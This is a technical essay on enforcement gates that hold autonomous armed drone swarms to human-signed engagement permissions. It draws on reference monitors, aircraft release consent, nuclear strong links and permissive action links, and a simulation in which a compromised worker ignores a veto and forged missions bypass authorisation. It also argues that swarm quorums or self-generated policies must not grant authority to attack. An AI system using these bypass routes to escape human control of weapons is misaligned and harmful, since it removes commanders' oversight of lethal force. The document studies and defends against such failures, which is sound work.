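When the faulty task allocator sent "arm" to vehicle 12 during the coastal search, the aircraft stayed safe because its enforcement gate checked the command against token 0417 and rejected it. The token is only data, so if the allocator could have reached the arming circuit by another route, the token's three valid signatures and force limit of zero would not have stopped the command. How well the limits hold in flight therefore depends on how engineers build the gate and where they put it.

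### Requirements for the gate

The requirements date from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported on the work of a panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel worried most about a legitimate user writing a program that takes control of the machine. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

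On an armed vehicle, "always invoked" means the check must run on every route to the weapon, including easily forgotten ones such as a maintenance port or a ground-test mode. Anderson adds that programs exempted from the check become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. So if an autopilot's self-test can pulse the release circuit without a check, the whole autopilot is part of that mechanism, and a reviewer has to verify all of it.

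Protection from tampering has to cover the gate's data as well as its program. An attacker who replaces the stored public key can make the unaltered program accept tokens signed with the attacker's own key. The count of remaining uses and the clock need the same protection.

The gate must be small because people can confirm the other two properties only by examining it. Anderson's example is a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it did not apply that check to most of the operating system, which read and wrote files on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and security teams had already broken into it several times.

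The mission software on a modern drone would fail for similar reasons, since it is large and engineers change it often. A gate that only verifies tokens and makes a few comparisons might need a few thousand lines of code. Anderson also warns that adding protection to a system after it is built is unlikely to make it secure. A buyer who wants to add a gate to an existing vehicle should expect to trace every wire that reaches the weapon.

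### The decision, in order

Suppose the brigade has approved one attack on the launcher beside the coast road, and vehicle 12 now holds a second token, 0418. The token allows one use of force at level 4 between 10:50 and 11:00, against a missile launcher within 50 m of a stated point. The mission software sends a fire request citing this token, and the gate makes eight checks (the values are invented).

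| Check | The gate continues if | What the gate relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Every signature in the token verifies | The force commander's public key, loaded before launch |
| Chain | Each link contains the digest of the one before, and every link allows this kind of action | The token |
| Holder | The last link names this vehicle's key | The vehicle's own key, in protected memory |
| Time | The weapon will strike inside every link's time window | A timer inside the gate |
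| Place | The vehicle and the expected point of impact are inside every link's area | Two position sources, and an angle sensor on the camera mount |
| Target class | Every link allows the label, and the classifier's digests match | The classifier, on the mission computer |
| Force | The command's level is within every link's limit | A table of levels inside the gate |
| Remaining count | At least one use is left | A count in the gate's permanent memory |

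If all eight checks pass, the gate reduces the count, writes a log entry and releases the weapon. If any check fails or a value is missing, it blocks the release and logs the failed check.

The gate checks the signature first because it can't trust any other field in the token until the signature verifies. It checks the count last because only that check changes anything. It deducts a use, and if that happened earlier, a command that was then refused could use up the only permitted engagement. The first three checks depend only on the token, so the gate can make them when the token arrives. It has to repeat the other five for every command.

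The gate should also copy the command into its own memory before checking it. Otherwise faulty software could alter the command after the gate approves it but before the weapon receives it. An approval should last only a moment, because the aircraft keeps moving after the check. If the gate keeps the circuit open to commands for 0.2 s, an aircraft at 20 m/s moves 4 m, which the area margin can absorb. If it keeps the circuit open for a minute, the aircraft can fire more than a kilometre from where it was when the gate approved the command.

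The target-class row is the weakest. Every other value comes from the gate's own memory or from sensors wired to it. The gate can't contain an image classifier, because classifiers are too large to test completely, so it has to accept a label from the mission computer. An intruder who controls that computer can label a water tanker "launcher". A separate processor that runs only the classifier and signs its labels would make this harder. The 50 m circle in token 0418 helps more, because a false label then works only on something close to the point staff had already chosen.

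A useful log entry contains the token number, the command, the component that requested it and the values the gate measured. The gate should write the entry before it releases the weapon, in memory that the mission software can read but not change. If each entry also contains a digest of the previous one, an investigator can tell whether someone has removed an entry from the middle of the log.

### Four places to put it

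The easiest place to put a gate is inside the mission software, as a function that the program calls before it fires. This catches honest mistakes if every programmer remembers to include the call. But any other code that can reach the weapon's driver can fire the weapon without calling the gate, and an error elsewhere in the program may overwrite the gate's memory. The gate fails all of Anderson's requirements if any part of the mission software is hostile or badly broken.

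Many processors can run a small program in an isolated area. Arm's TrustZone, for example, divides a chip into a secure side and a normal side, and the designer can reserve memory and output pins for the secure side. If only the secure side can drive the pin leading to the weapon, the mission software has to send that side a request. This adds no weight and little cost. But the two sides share a chip and a power supply, so a chip flaw or a voltage disturbance can affect both.

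A separate controller has its own processor, memory and clock, and exchanges only a few simple messages with the mission computer, so a programming error in the mission software can't overwrite the controller's memory. Anderson's panel also recommended evaluating operating systems whose functions ran on physically separate machines. It is easy to add the controller but leave the old wire between the mission computer and the weapon in place, which lets the mission computer bypass the controller.

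The gate can also be a switch in the line that carries the firing energy. While the switch is open, a command from anywhere else cannot send that energy to the weapon. US bomb racks have a similar safety interlock. Under *MIL-STD-2088B*, a drive mechanism moves the interlock to its armed position on the aircraft's command, and the design must let it return to safe when the intent to release ends or the rack loses power, so a cut cable leaves the rack safe. The standard also lets a buyer require an override system for the interlock. On a swarm vehicle, an override would be another path to the weapon, and a reviewer should give it a row in the path table.

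For lethal force, the best arrangement is a separate controller that decides whether to allow engagement and is the only component able to close the weapon's switch. The controller is needed because a switch can't verify a signature, and without the switch the controller might not control the weapon. On a one-way attack drone, the switch belongs in the line to the fuze. For a siren or a searchlight, an isolated area of the main processor is probably enough.

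### Release consent on aircraft

Crewed aircraft have long had part of this arrangement. MIL-STD-1760 is the US standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and its stores (the weapons and equipment it carries). The newest version listed on EverySpec's *MIL-STD-1760 Rev. D* page is revision E, from October 2007. The aircraft controls a store mainly through messages on a digital data bus, a cable that several devices share. The U.S. Air Force's *Design Principles and Practices for Implementation of MIL-STD-1760 in Aircraft and Stores* (1987) lists release consent separately from the bus, as a discrete signal, which is either on or off.

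Tonex, a company that trains engineers on the standard, explains that a store will accept a hazardous command, such as one that arms a warhead, only while release consent is on. A faulty message on the bus is therefore not enough to arm the weapon. Engineers test the bus and release consent separately, and SAE International's *Validation Methods for MIL-STD-1760B Aircraft Station Interfaces* has a table of checks for each. Under SAE International's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012), a fuze that uses this type of interface can itself monitor whether the release was intentional.

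The release consent signal doesn't identify who consented or to which target. On a drone, it may not be independent of the bus messages either. If the mission computer controls both, one software error can send the messages and switch on consent. The enforcement gate should therefore control release consent and leave the bus to the mission computer. This suits a designer who has to use existing weapons, because a store built to the standard already won't arm without the signal.

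Two gaps remain. First, the Air Force report lists jettison, the emergency dropping of a store, among the functions outside the standard, so a weapon may leave the aircraft by a route that release consent doesn't cover. Its fuze then has to stay safe. Second, an accident can imitate an on-off signal. The report gives typical examples of the noise that nearby electric fields and power switching induce on the release consent line. Designers can filter out ordinary noise, but in a crash the line might touch a live wire.

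### Strong links in nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons had to assume that an aircraft carrying one might crash and burn. In the Sandia National Laboratories report *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992) argue that nobody can reliably keep stray electricity away from an arming switch in a burning aircraft. The switch, known as a strong link, therefore ignores ordinary power and responds only to a unique signal, a fixed sequence of two kinds of event, A and B. Each correct event moves the switch forward one position, and one wrong event locks it in the safe state.

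A sequence of 24 events has 2²⁴ possible patterns, so a purely random source would produce the right one about once in 17 million tries (illustrative). But damaged equipment isn't random. A shorted circuit may send the same pulse repeatedly or alternate between two. Mueller and colleagues therefore don't rely on that figure, and choose patterns that such regular behaviour is even less likely to produce than a random source is.

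In a typical design, the weapon contains the pattern that opens the strong link, in the form of steel teeth inside the link. The rule against storing the pattern applies to the computers and cables between the operator and the weapon. To send the signal, a person has to insert a separate object that holds the pattern, such as a memory plug or a smart card. The equipment in between must pass on one event at a time and treat every event alike, because a computer that held the whole sequence could send it after a single fault. If the equipment meets these requirements, engineers don't have to prove that every cable and circuit board behaves safely in a fire.

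The generator in the cockpit still needs checking. Sandia National Laboratories' *CM-458/U Signal Comparator* describes a device the laboratory developed to accept a proper signal and reject an improper one.

Mueller and colleagues also advise against relying on a circuit that detects an accidental signal and then blocks it, since the accident may disable that circuit. For a swarm, this favours a switch that stays open until the gate closes it over one that stays closed until the gate detects a bad command, because the second kind blocks the command only if the gate is still working when it arrives.

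The unique signal is a safety measure and gives little protection against an enemy, because the pattern is usually unclassified and anyone who knows it and can reach the line can send it. Nuclear weapons have separate codes to guard against unauthorised use. An armed drone faces both accidents and attackers, so it needs signatures as well as an electrical path that a short circuit can't easily close. A signed token protects against attackers better than a fixed pattern does, because the vehicle can use its public key to check a permission but not to create one.

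The two can be combined by having the approval carry the pattern that closes the switch, so that the vehicle doesn't hold the pattern until the approval arrives. The protection would be weaker than a true strong link's, because the message delivers the whole pattern to the controller at once. A loose wire would still be less likely to produce the pattern by accident than to produce a steady voltage.

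### The Guarded Swarms simulation

The most direct experimental evidence on where to enforce permissions comes from a simulation of Guarded Swarms, an architecture that *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes as two layers. The first layer is software that turns sensor reports into missions and requires human authorisation before it releases one. The second is an analogue circuit board on each vehicle, between the controller and the motors, with separate guards against hazards such as a steep tilt, a nearby obstacle or overheating. Any one guard can block a command. The guards run no software, so an intruder on the network has no code to change in them.

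Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, built the software layer and replaced the circuit boards with a separate program for each vehicle. Two simulated quadcopters and one ground vehicle, all unarmed, run the real PX4 autopilot code and guard a 400 m square of coast. When a small intruder drone flies in from the sea at 6 m/s, the mission is for one quadcopter to intercept it while the ground vehicle observes.

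A mission requires two sensor checks and a supervisor's authorisation. Radar and a radio receiver must report the same object within 3 s of each other, which makes it a candidate. A camera must then confirm it within another 3 s, which makes it a confirmed threat, valid for 10 s. The supervisor's authorisation, valid for 15 s, must be for the same target and in force while the threat is still valid. In 20 normal runs with immediate authorisation, a mission formed every time, on average 12.2 s after the first detection. The intruder spent nearly all of that time flying into range of the remaining sensors.

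Borghoff and colleagues then tried to get a mission out of bad evidence, with 20 runs for each of three cases:

- **Conflicting evidence.** The radio receiver labelled the intruder as civilian traffic, and the software never formed a candidate.
- **Stale evidence.** The camera's confirmation arrived too late to join the candidate, so the software never confirmed a threat.
- **No authorisation.** The software confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run, but the supervisor had refused, and no mission followed.

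No mission formed in any of the 60 runs. Each case had only 20 runs, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16 per cent, and all the runs used the same stretch of coast. No mission formed in 20 runs each with the radar, the radio receiver or the camera switched off. None formed either when the intruder approached from outside the camera's fixed view. Losing the acoustic sensor made no difference.

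#### How long an approval can wait

When the supervisor's approval came 0, 5 or 10 s after the first confirmation, a mission followed in all 20 runs at each delay, but none followed when it came after 20 s. The intruder was in the camera's view for about 8.5 s and each confirmation stayed valid for 10 s, so the threat had expired at about 18.5 s, before the 20 s approval arrived.

This is a good property for a weapon because it stops a late approval from applying to a situation that has changed. But the lifetime of the evidence also sets how long a person has to think, and Borghoff and colleagues advise designers to allow for the expected decision time. The two aims conflict. A 30-second lifetime would let the approval at 20 s through, but an intruder at 6 m/s can move 180 m in that time.

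The software also had a small flaw in that it started the 10 s when it confirmed the threat, although the camera evidence could already be about 2 s old. A confirmation should inherit the age of its oldest evidence, just as a token inherits the earliest expiry in its chain. Borghoff and colleagues identified this correction but left it for later. Changing the time allowed for radar and radio evidence to agree, from 0.5 s to 4 s, did not affect whether a mission formed.

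#### A veto in the wrong place

In the next experiments, the researchers attacked the system. The "worker" below is the program on each vehicle that turns a mission into flight commands.

| Attack | Arrangement | Result in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Forged mission message | Honest worker applies the veto | No collisions; closest approach 6.2 m |
| Forged mission message | Independent gate applies the veto | No collisions; closest approach 6.3 m |
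| Compromised worker | Worker applies the veto | 10 collisions, at 4.9 m/s |
| Compromised worker | Independent gate applies the veto | No collisions; stopped 5.9 m away |
| Forged sensor reports | Supervisor authorises | 10 missions against a target that did not exist |
| Forged sensor reports | Supervisor refuses | No missions |

The two compromised-worker rows are the most valuable result because they differ only in where the veto was enforced. In both, the same safety program issued a veto when the aircraft came too close to a building. In the first arrangement, the veto went to the worker, which ignored it and passed an average of 18 unsafe commands per run to the autopilot. In the second, commands had to go through a separate gate, and no unsafe ones got through. The veto took effect within about 95 ms of the sensor reporting the building closer than 10 m. A weapon gate would fail in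 the same way as the first arrangement if it only returned a refusal to the mission software and relied on that software to comply.

The forged mission caused no collisions, but it bypassed human authorisation because the dispatch software accepted it on a channel where nothing authenticated messages. ROS 2's access control could have kept an outsider off that channel. The safety program stopped the aircraft only because a building was in the way. Over open water, the aircraft would presumably have carried out the mission.

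Its guards covered nearby obstacles, tilt, battery level and height. None checked for authorisation, so an aircraft flying level in clear air with a charged battery could have released a weapon without triggering any of them. The experiment gives good evidence of where to put a gate, but it doesn't show that a gate can stop an unpermitted engagement. Testing that would require repeating the forged-mission attack, with no building in the way, against a gate that also verifies a token.

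Requiring approval gives only limited protection against forged sensor reports. The software combined false radar, radio and camera reports into a convincing threat every time, leaving the supervisor's decision as the only barrier. The supervisor was a script that answered as instructed, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person would have detected the forgery.

#### Stopped clocks

The safety program rejected sensor readings that were too old, which made its clock a target. When the researchers held the clock at zero, the program vetoed every command and the healthy vehicle stayed on the ground in all 10 runs. When they instead froze the clock at a plausible time and then stopped the sensors, the program failed to detect the stale readings in all 10 runs. It still vetoed a command when a new reading showed an obstacle 5 m away, because that check doesn't use the clock. Borghoff and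 colleagues recommend a free-running timer on the safety board. A weapon gate needs the same kind of timer to enforce its token's time window, since a frozen clock would let the gate accept an expired permission.

#### One authorisation and two aircraft

An early version of the simulation produced an unplanned collision when both quadcopters set off for the same target. Starting a mission did not use up its authorisation, so while the authorisation remained valid, each new confirmation of the threat released another mission with a new number. The dispatch software ignored repeated mission numbers, but it accepted these missions because their numbers differed. It chose the nearest aircraft for each mission, and the nearest aircraft changed as the intruder moved.

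Vehicles 11 and 12 could both attack the launcher on a single approval because they were out of contact. Here the software had perfect contact and still assigned two aircraft to one target. The researchers corrected the fault by assigning each target only once. For a weapon, the limit on uses should be attached to the original approval, so that it covers every message derived from that approval, whatever the message's number.

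The safety program was running but didn't prevent the crash. Each aircraft's obstacle sensor was a single forward-pointing beam, and the two aircraft approached each other outside those beams. The tilt guard triggered after the impact, but its response was to hold position, which can't right a capsized aircraft.

#### Software in place of hardware

All the programs ran on one computer, so the simulation couldn't test the architecture's central claim, that the board keeps working when an attacker controls the vehicle's software. The safety program also shared its communication software with everything else, which made it measurably less reliable. When the researchers tested the program alone, it blocked every unsafe command in four runs but let one of 400 through in the fifth, which they attribute to timing jitter. A single stray release command fires the weapon, whereas a stray motor command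 may do no harm because a correct one follows a fraction of a second later.

The simulation also provides little evidence about large swarms. A test with fleets of up to 16 aircraft always produced two tasks per mission, but it ran only the dispatch step. Testing a weapon gate would require real circuits and a count of every command that gets past it.

### Delay and a new point of failure

The cryptography adds little to the firing delay that users may object to, because the gate can verify the signatures when the token arrives, leaving only much quicker comparisons for the moment of firing. The 95 ms delay in the simulation mostly reflects its software rather than real circuits, and even that amounts to only 1.9 m of flight at 20 m/s.

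Waiting for a person takes far longer than the gate's own check, but a gate doesn't always require it. If a swarm has to stop an incoming drone within five seconds, a commander can sign a permission in advance that covers only uncrewed aircraft inside a small area for an hour. The gate then adds only milliseconds. For the gravest actions, Oktenli proposes in his Modern War Institute article that the system should wait for a limited time and abort if authority hasn't arrived. He also argues that commanders won't use autonomous weapons confidently unless they can set bounds on them. That is a reasonable opinion, but a unit under attack may disagree.

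The concern about reliability is more serious, because the gate is one more part that can break. It can refuse a valid command or allow an invalid one, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. As an illustration, a gate might wrongly refuse 1 valid command in 1,000 and wrongly allow 1 invalid command in 10,000, with failures independent of one another.

| Arrangement | Valid commands refused | Invalid commands allowed |
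|---|---|---|
| One gate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two gates, both must agree | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Two gates, either is enough | 1 in a million | 2 in 10,000 |

Requiring two gates to agree doubles a small loss of availability but cuts wrongful releases by a factor of 10,000, which is usually a good trade-off for lethal force. This reduction depends on the gates failing independently, and two gates running the same program will share its errors.

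The damage from a wrongful refusal also depends on what the gate controls. The Guarded Swarms board controls the motors, so a stopped clock kept the whole vehicle on the ground. An enforcement gate should control only the weapon. If the gate breaks, the aircraft can still search, report and fly home, and the ground crew unloads it as they would after any mission without firing.

A wrongful refusal by the gate may be fatal to soldiers who depend on the swarm to stop an incoming missile. It is better to guard against this by assigning more than one armed vehicle to the task, each with its own gate and its own share of the permitted uses, and by testing each gate before launch, than by adding a bypass switch. A hurried crew or a faulty program could use the switch to get round every limit at once. To test a gate, the crew disconnects the weapon and sends one command that the gate should allow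 and one that it should refuse. If either result is wrong, the crew keeps the vehicle on the ground.

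## Approving a change in mid-mission from outside the swarm

The enforcement gate can block a command, but it can't enlarge the permission it checks the command against. Missions can change, though. When vehicle 12 found a launcher at 10:42, the mission commander wanted to attack it but had no authority to do so. If the swarm could grant the missing permission itself, its software could drop the limits that people signed before launch whenever it found a reason to. The change therefore needs external authorisation: someone outside the swarm must approve it with a key that no vehicle holds.

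### Which changes need approval

A vehicle can make a proposed change on the spot if it would permit only acts the vehicle may already perform. If the change would permit even one new act, it needs authorisation from outside the swarm.

The comparison has to cover whole acts, because a change can shrink most fields and still authorize something new. An attack on the launcher needs only a tenth of the search area and a ninth of the search time, but it adds lethal force. Comparing sizes also fails, because a polygon moved 1 km inland stays the same size but covers new ground.

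| Change | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A larger or relocated area, a new height band, or a smaller boundary margin | Acts in new places |
| An earlier start or a later end | Acts at new times |
| A new target class | New kinds of target |
| A higher force limit, or a lower level assigned to an existing command | Stronger effects |
| More uses of force, or a reset count | More attacks |
| A new classifier, class list or firing rule, or a lower confidence threshold | Objects that the old software would have left alone |
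| Another issuer's public key | Whatever that issuer later grants |
| Removal of a limit that a vehicle added in flight | Acts that the vehicle had given up |

Nobody can prove that a retrained classifier accepts only objects that the old one accepted, so a new classifier needs approval even if its makers call it stricter. Raising the confidence threshold on the same classifier does narrow the permission. The vehicle should add the higher threshold as an extra limit and leave the original file unchanged, because editing the file would change its digest and stop every engagement. The last row also covers restoring a permission lost through jamming, which has its own difficulties.

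The chain of grants determines who must approve a change. Extending the search to noon falls within the brigade's grant to the mission commander, so he can sign that change himself. Lethal force falls outside his grant but within the brigade's, so the brigade must approve it. A seventh engagement would need the force commander's approval.

### The exchange, step by step

1. The vehicle's gate creates a fresh random number and stores it. The vehicle then sends a signed request with that number, the permission it wants, a digest of its evidence and digests of its software. It also sends the evidence itself, such as pictures and a track.
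2. Each approver's device verifies the vehicle's signature and recomputes the digest from the evidence it received. It shows the approver the evidence and every difference between the current permission and the proposed one.
3. Each approver refuses, or signs the complete new permission together with the random number and the digests.
4. The gate verifies the signatures and confirms that the random number and digests match those in its request. It then deletes the random number, so the same approval can't work again.
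5. When a fire command arrives, the gate makes its usual eight checks and also compares the present situation with the one in the request. If the evidence has changed, it refuses.

The random number ties the approval to one request, so replaying the approval has no effect. Without the evidence digest, a hostile computer between the vehicle and the approvers could show them a picture of a different truck. The digest gives no protection if an intruder controls the vehicle's own cameras or mission computer, because the false pictures will then match their digest.

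Approvers should sign the text of the new permission, because a signed "yes" alone could be attached to a different permission. Each approver's device also has to build its display from the same bytes it signs. If one program draws the screen and another prepares the data for signature, a fault could show an officer a 2 km square while she signs for a 20 km square.

The system also needs a definition of "the evidence has changed." Every new video frame has a different digest, so a byte-by-byte comparison would cancel every approval within a second. The gate can instead compare a few stored values: the object's position, its label, whether the vehicle has tracked it without a break, and the software digests. With these values, the gate will not detect a bus that pulls up beside the launcher unless the classifier recognises the bus and a limit covers it. Making approvals expire quickly is the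 main protection against changes that nobody thought to list.

### Ten minutes beside the coast road

At 10:43 the mission commander asks the brigade for permission to attack the launcher, and vehicle 12 sends its request. The brigade's officers see these differences (all values are invented):

| Field | Permission 0417 | Proposed permission 0418 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 to 12 | 12 only |
| Actions | Navigate, sense, classify, track, report | Arm, engage |
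| Area | Strip, 10 km by 4 km | Square, 2 km by 2 km, around the launcher |
| Time | 10:00 to 11:30 | 10:50 to 11:00 |
| Classes it may engage | None | Missile launcher, within 50 m of a stated point |
| Highest force level | 0 | 4 |
| Uses of force | 0 | 1 |

Two still pictures of 100 kB each take about 6 s to arrive over a 256 kbit/s link and 2 minutes 47 seconds over a 9.6 kbit/s link. The longer delay could tempt a designer to send only the label, which would leave the officers with nothing to judge except the machine's conclusion.

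Two of the brigade's three approving officers sign by 10:47, and vehicle 12 stores the new token beside the old one. It continues to search under 0417. At 20 m/s it can cross the square in 100 s, so the area is large enough to allow a choice of approach, but the aircraft cannot use its new authority elsewhere along the coast.

If the launcher drives 300 m down the road at 10:52, the gate blocks firing, and the officers must review a new request. The gate also blocks firing if the mission computer restarts with an older classifier. If the vehicle fires at 10:55, its count drops to zero, and the permission does not cover a second launcher that appears a minute later, however high the software's confidence. The token expires at 11:00 whether or not anyone has used it.

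### How many people should approve

One approver is a weak point in two ways, because he may be out of contact or a thief may have his key. Requiring approval from *k* of *n* people can help with both. If each person is reachable with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* are reachable is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

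where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. The same formula gives the chance that an enemy holds enough keys, with *p* as the chance of compromise per key. The table assumes 90 per cent reachability and a 1 per cent chance of compromise (illustrative).

| Approvals required | Enough approvers reachable | Enough keys compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 90% | 1% |
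| Two of two | 81% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.001% |

Requiring approval from two of three approvers is more secure than relying on a single approver and results in fewer missed approvals. Requiring two of two is also secure but results in many missed approvals. For a brigade, two of three is a reasonable starting point.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all three officers depend on one relay that works 95 per cent of the time, two of them are reachable in only 0.95 × 97.2 = 92.3 per cent of cases. If they keep their keys on the same model of laptop, one flaw could expose all three. The officers should therefore work in different places, use different links and, where possible, sign on different equipment.

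### Separate signatures or one shared key

The simplest arrangement gives each officer his own key. The permission lists three public keys, and the gate requires two valid signatures. A threshold signature scheme replaces the three public keys with one, whose private key exists only as shares. Producing a signature requires the shares of any *k* holders.

The shares come from a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. When any two of three holders can recover the secret, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the line is *y* = 5 + 3*x* and the holders receive the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, their shares are 8, 11 and 14. Two points fix a line, so the first and third holders can recover the secret as 1.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 14 = 5. One share alone doesn't determine the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real schemes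 do this arithmetic modulo a huge prime, and use a curve of degree *k* − 1 when they need *k* shares.

A threshold signature lets several holders of key shares sign together without ever reassembling the private key. In the Schnorr scheme, a signer with private key *x* picks a random number *r*, computes a challenge *c* from the message, and publishes *s* = *r* + *cx*. Because *s* is a sum, each holder can compute a part of it from their own share of *x* and their own random number, and the weighted parts add up to *s*. FROST, a threshold version of Schnorr, takes two rounds. The holders first exchange commitments to their random numbers, then send parts tied to those commitments and to the message. Threshold BLS signatures need only one round but take more computation to verify.

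Rochford, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Securely Scaling Autonomy*, tested seven open-source libraries for threshold signatures and group messaging, with drone swarms in mind. The 2025 preprint of *Securely Scaling Autonomy* gives these results for signatures:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Signing with FROST, 100 nodes, Zcash library | 28.91 ms |
| Signing with FROST, 100 nodes, Bank of Italy library | 291.07 ms |
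| Generating a shared key, 100 nodes, Zcash library | 24.4 s |
| Slowdown on the worst simulated network, 40 nodes | FROST 76%, BLS 10% |
| Extra time per signature when the group grows from 20 to 40 | FROST 15%, BLS about 20% |

Generating the key is slow because every member sends shares to every other member and checks the shares it receives. Having a trusted dealer hand out the shares is nearly 200 times as fast at 100 nodes, but the dealer then knows the whole key. The slowdown on a bad network is for one cycle of generating a key, signing and verifying. When a group reused its key for many signatures on a moderately poor network, the Zcash version of FROST was about 20 ms faster per signature.

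These figures are a weaker guide to a real swarm than their precision suggests. The tests ran on a PC, which has far more computing power than a small drone. An AI coding assistant had also given the network simulations different rules for resending lost messages, and the researchers had to leave out two of the four. It is still safe to conclude that three officers at a brigade will spend much longer thinking than the cryptography takes. Even the slow step is much faster in a small group, since the fastest library needed about 3,000 times as long for a full cycle with 100 nodes as with five.

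A signature made with a shared key doesn't show which officers took part, so an investigator who has only the token can't tell who approved the attack. A large quantum computer would also break both FROST and BLS. Two separate ML-DSA-65 signatures should resist one, and they total 6,618 bytes, which take 5.5 s to send over the 9.6 kbit/s link. That delay is worth accepting for lethal force because the signatures identify both officers.

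The same benchmark covers Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard that gives a changing group a common encryption key. Adding a member with the OpenMLS library took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long in a group of 100 as in a group of 10, and removing a member with Cisco's MLSpp took up to 8.3 times as long. Swarms can also use MLS only to produce keys and leave encryption to another program. For a 1,024-byte message in a group of ten, this cut the time for one cycle by a factor of 20, but it drops the sender's signature from each message, so a bare message reading "approved" could have come from any member of the group. A permission token is still safe on such a channel because it carries its own signatures.

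### Why the vehicles can't vote for it

Threshold signatures work equally well when the holders are vehicles, and several researchers want swarms to use them this way. *Securely Scaling Autonomy* describes swarms of 5 to 100 aircraft that may lose contact with their controllers and have to decide by quorum. It tests thresholds of 33 and 66 per cent, and suggests the higher one for decisions that put the mission or human life at risk. Such decisions need not involve firing a weapon, and the paper cites the British position that a human stays responsible for lethal weapons, but a designer could still take the 66 per cent quorum as sufficient for an engagement.

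A quorum lets the other vehicles outvote one that has a cracked lens or a computer that an intruder has taken over. Leslie Lamport and colleagues showed that a group whose members may send conflicting messages needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to reach agreement despite *m* faulty ones. A swarm of twelve vehicles can therefore tolerate three faulty ones.

But the guarantee depends on that limit of three, and similar vehicles tend to make the same errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each vehicle's classifier has a 1 per cent chance of misidentifying a crane, and that eight of twelve votes are enough. If the errors were independent, the swarm would misidentify the crane about once in 20 trillion cases. If all twelve vehicles run the same classifier and see the crane from similar angles, they will usually make the same error, so the swarm misidentifies it in nearly 1 per cent of cases and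 the vote adds almost nothing to one vehicle's report.

An enemy makes this worse. In *A Rubicon*, Geer argues that spares are the obvious remedy for parts that wear out, but that redundancy adds to the risk from deliberate attacks because every copy has the same weakness. Someone who finds a paint pattern that the classifier labels "launcher" can use it to fool the whole swarm.

A swarm could address this by mixing different sensors and software from different makers. Its votes would then be much better evidence, but they still wouldn't be permission to attack, however good the sensors or large the majority. When twelve vehicles correctly agree that an object is a launcher, they have established what it is, but nobody with engagement authority has decided to attack it. The captain in the sensor cell had also established what the object was when the vehicle rightly refused her order.

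Peers can safely use their information to withhold or reduce authority to engage, but not to create it. If vehicle 7 sees people beside the launcher, it may send vehicle 12 a signed message to hold fire, and vehicle 12 should obey without a vote. A captured vehicle could block the brigade's attack by sending holds all morning. That can be serious when the swarm is protecting somebody, so the ground station should be able to identify the sender of each hold and exclude that vehicle. The designer has to accept some of this risk, because any rule that lets a majority of vehicles override a hold also lets them restore authority by vote.

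### Devices that write their own rules

A related idea is to let each device write its own policy, the rules it applies to requests. In *Self-Generation of Access Control Policies*, Calo, Verma and colleagues (2018) note that administrators ordinarily grant access rights in advance and revoke them by hand, which works poorly when devices move and their surroundings change. They propose that the protected resource generate and manage its own rules according to context. In *Generative Policy model for Autonomic Management*, Verma, Calo and colleagues similarly object that fixed rules require a manager to predict every condition.

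The brigade faced this problem, since nobody had predicted the launcher. A device that generates rules would not have needed to wait for two officers, but it would have had to derive the right to attack from some broader aim. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (2019) describes services that do something similar in shared machine learning. People supply objectives as guidance, and the services write policies to meet them. Many harmful acts would serve an objective such as "protect the coast road", so it can't replace a limit on area, target or force.

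*How to prevent Skynet from forming* (Calo, Verma and colleagues, 2018) discusses mechanisms to keep military devices that determine their own policies from turning malignant. The intersection rule is a simple mechanism of this sort for an armed swarm. A vehicle may write itself any rule, but the gate allows only acts that the signed permission also allows. Generated rules can therefore make a vehicle more cautious near a school or in fog, and a badly generated one can at worst make the mission fail.

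*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* also notes that when the context goes beyond the training examples, the system may need new data and a revised policy model. On an armed vehicle, a person should review the situation at that point, because the software has the least experience of it and a revised model might permit actions that the old one did not.

*Blockchain and AI* (2026) recommends distributed decisions on security policy with no central authority, and rules that modify themselves as threats change, with a blockchain (a shared record that no single member can rewrite) to keep them accountable. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, but does not resolve the tension between the two approaches. They are compatible if distributed decisions can only tighten the rules. A blockchain would reliably record a vehicle's decision to permit itself more force, but recording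 the decision would not authorise it.

### Older systems that keep approval apart

Since the 1960s, some nuclear weapons have had devices that stop the people holding them from using them without permission. A permissive action link (PAL), built into or attached to a weapon, prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for US nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were on allied territory. Soldiers guarding or moving a weapon could then not arm it without the code, and neither could an enemy who captured it. Later versions lock after a limited number of wrong codes, and the longest codes have 12 digits.

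A PAL code is less specific than permission 0418 because it unlocks the weapon without naming a target or a place. It is still a useful model for a swarm because the code is kept from the people who hold the weapon.

The military resisted PALs for years, partly because a fault or a missing code might disable the weapons in a crisis. According to the nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair, Strategic Air Command responded to that worry by setting the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and until 1977 crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their launch checklist. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If Blair is right, the lock gave no protection for years. People who fear that approval won't reach them have a strong reason to defeat the system, which is another argument for requiring two of three rather than two of two.

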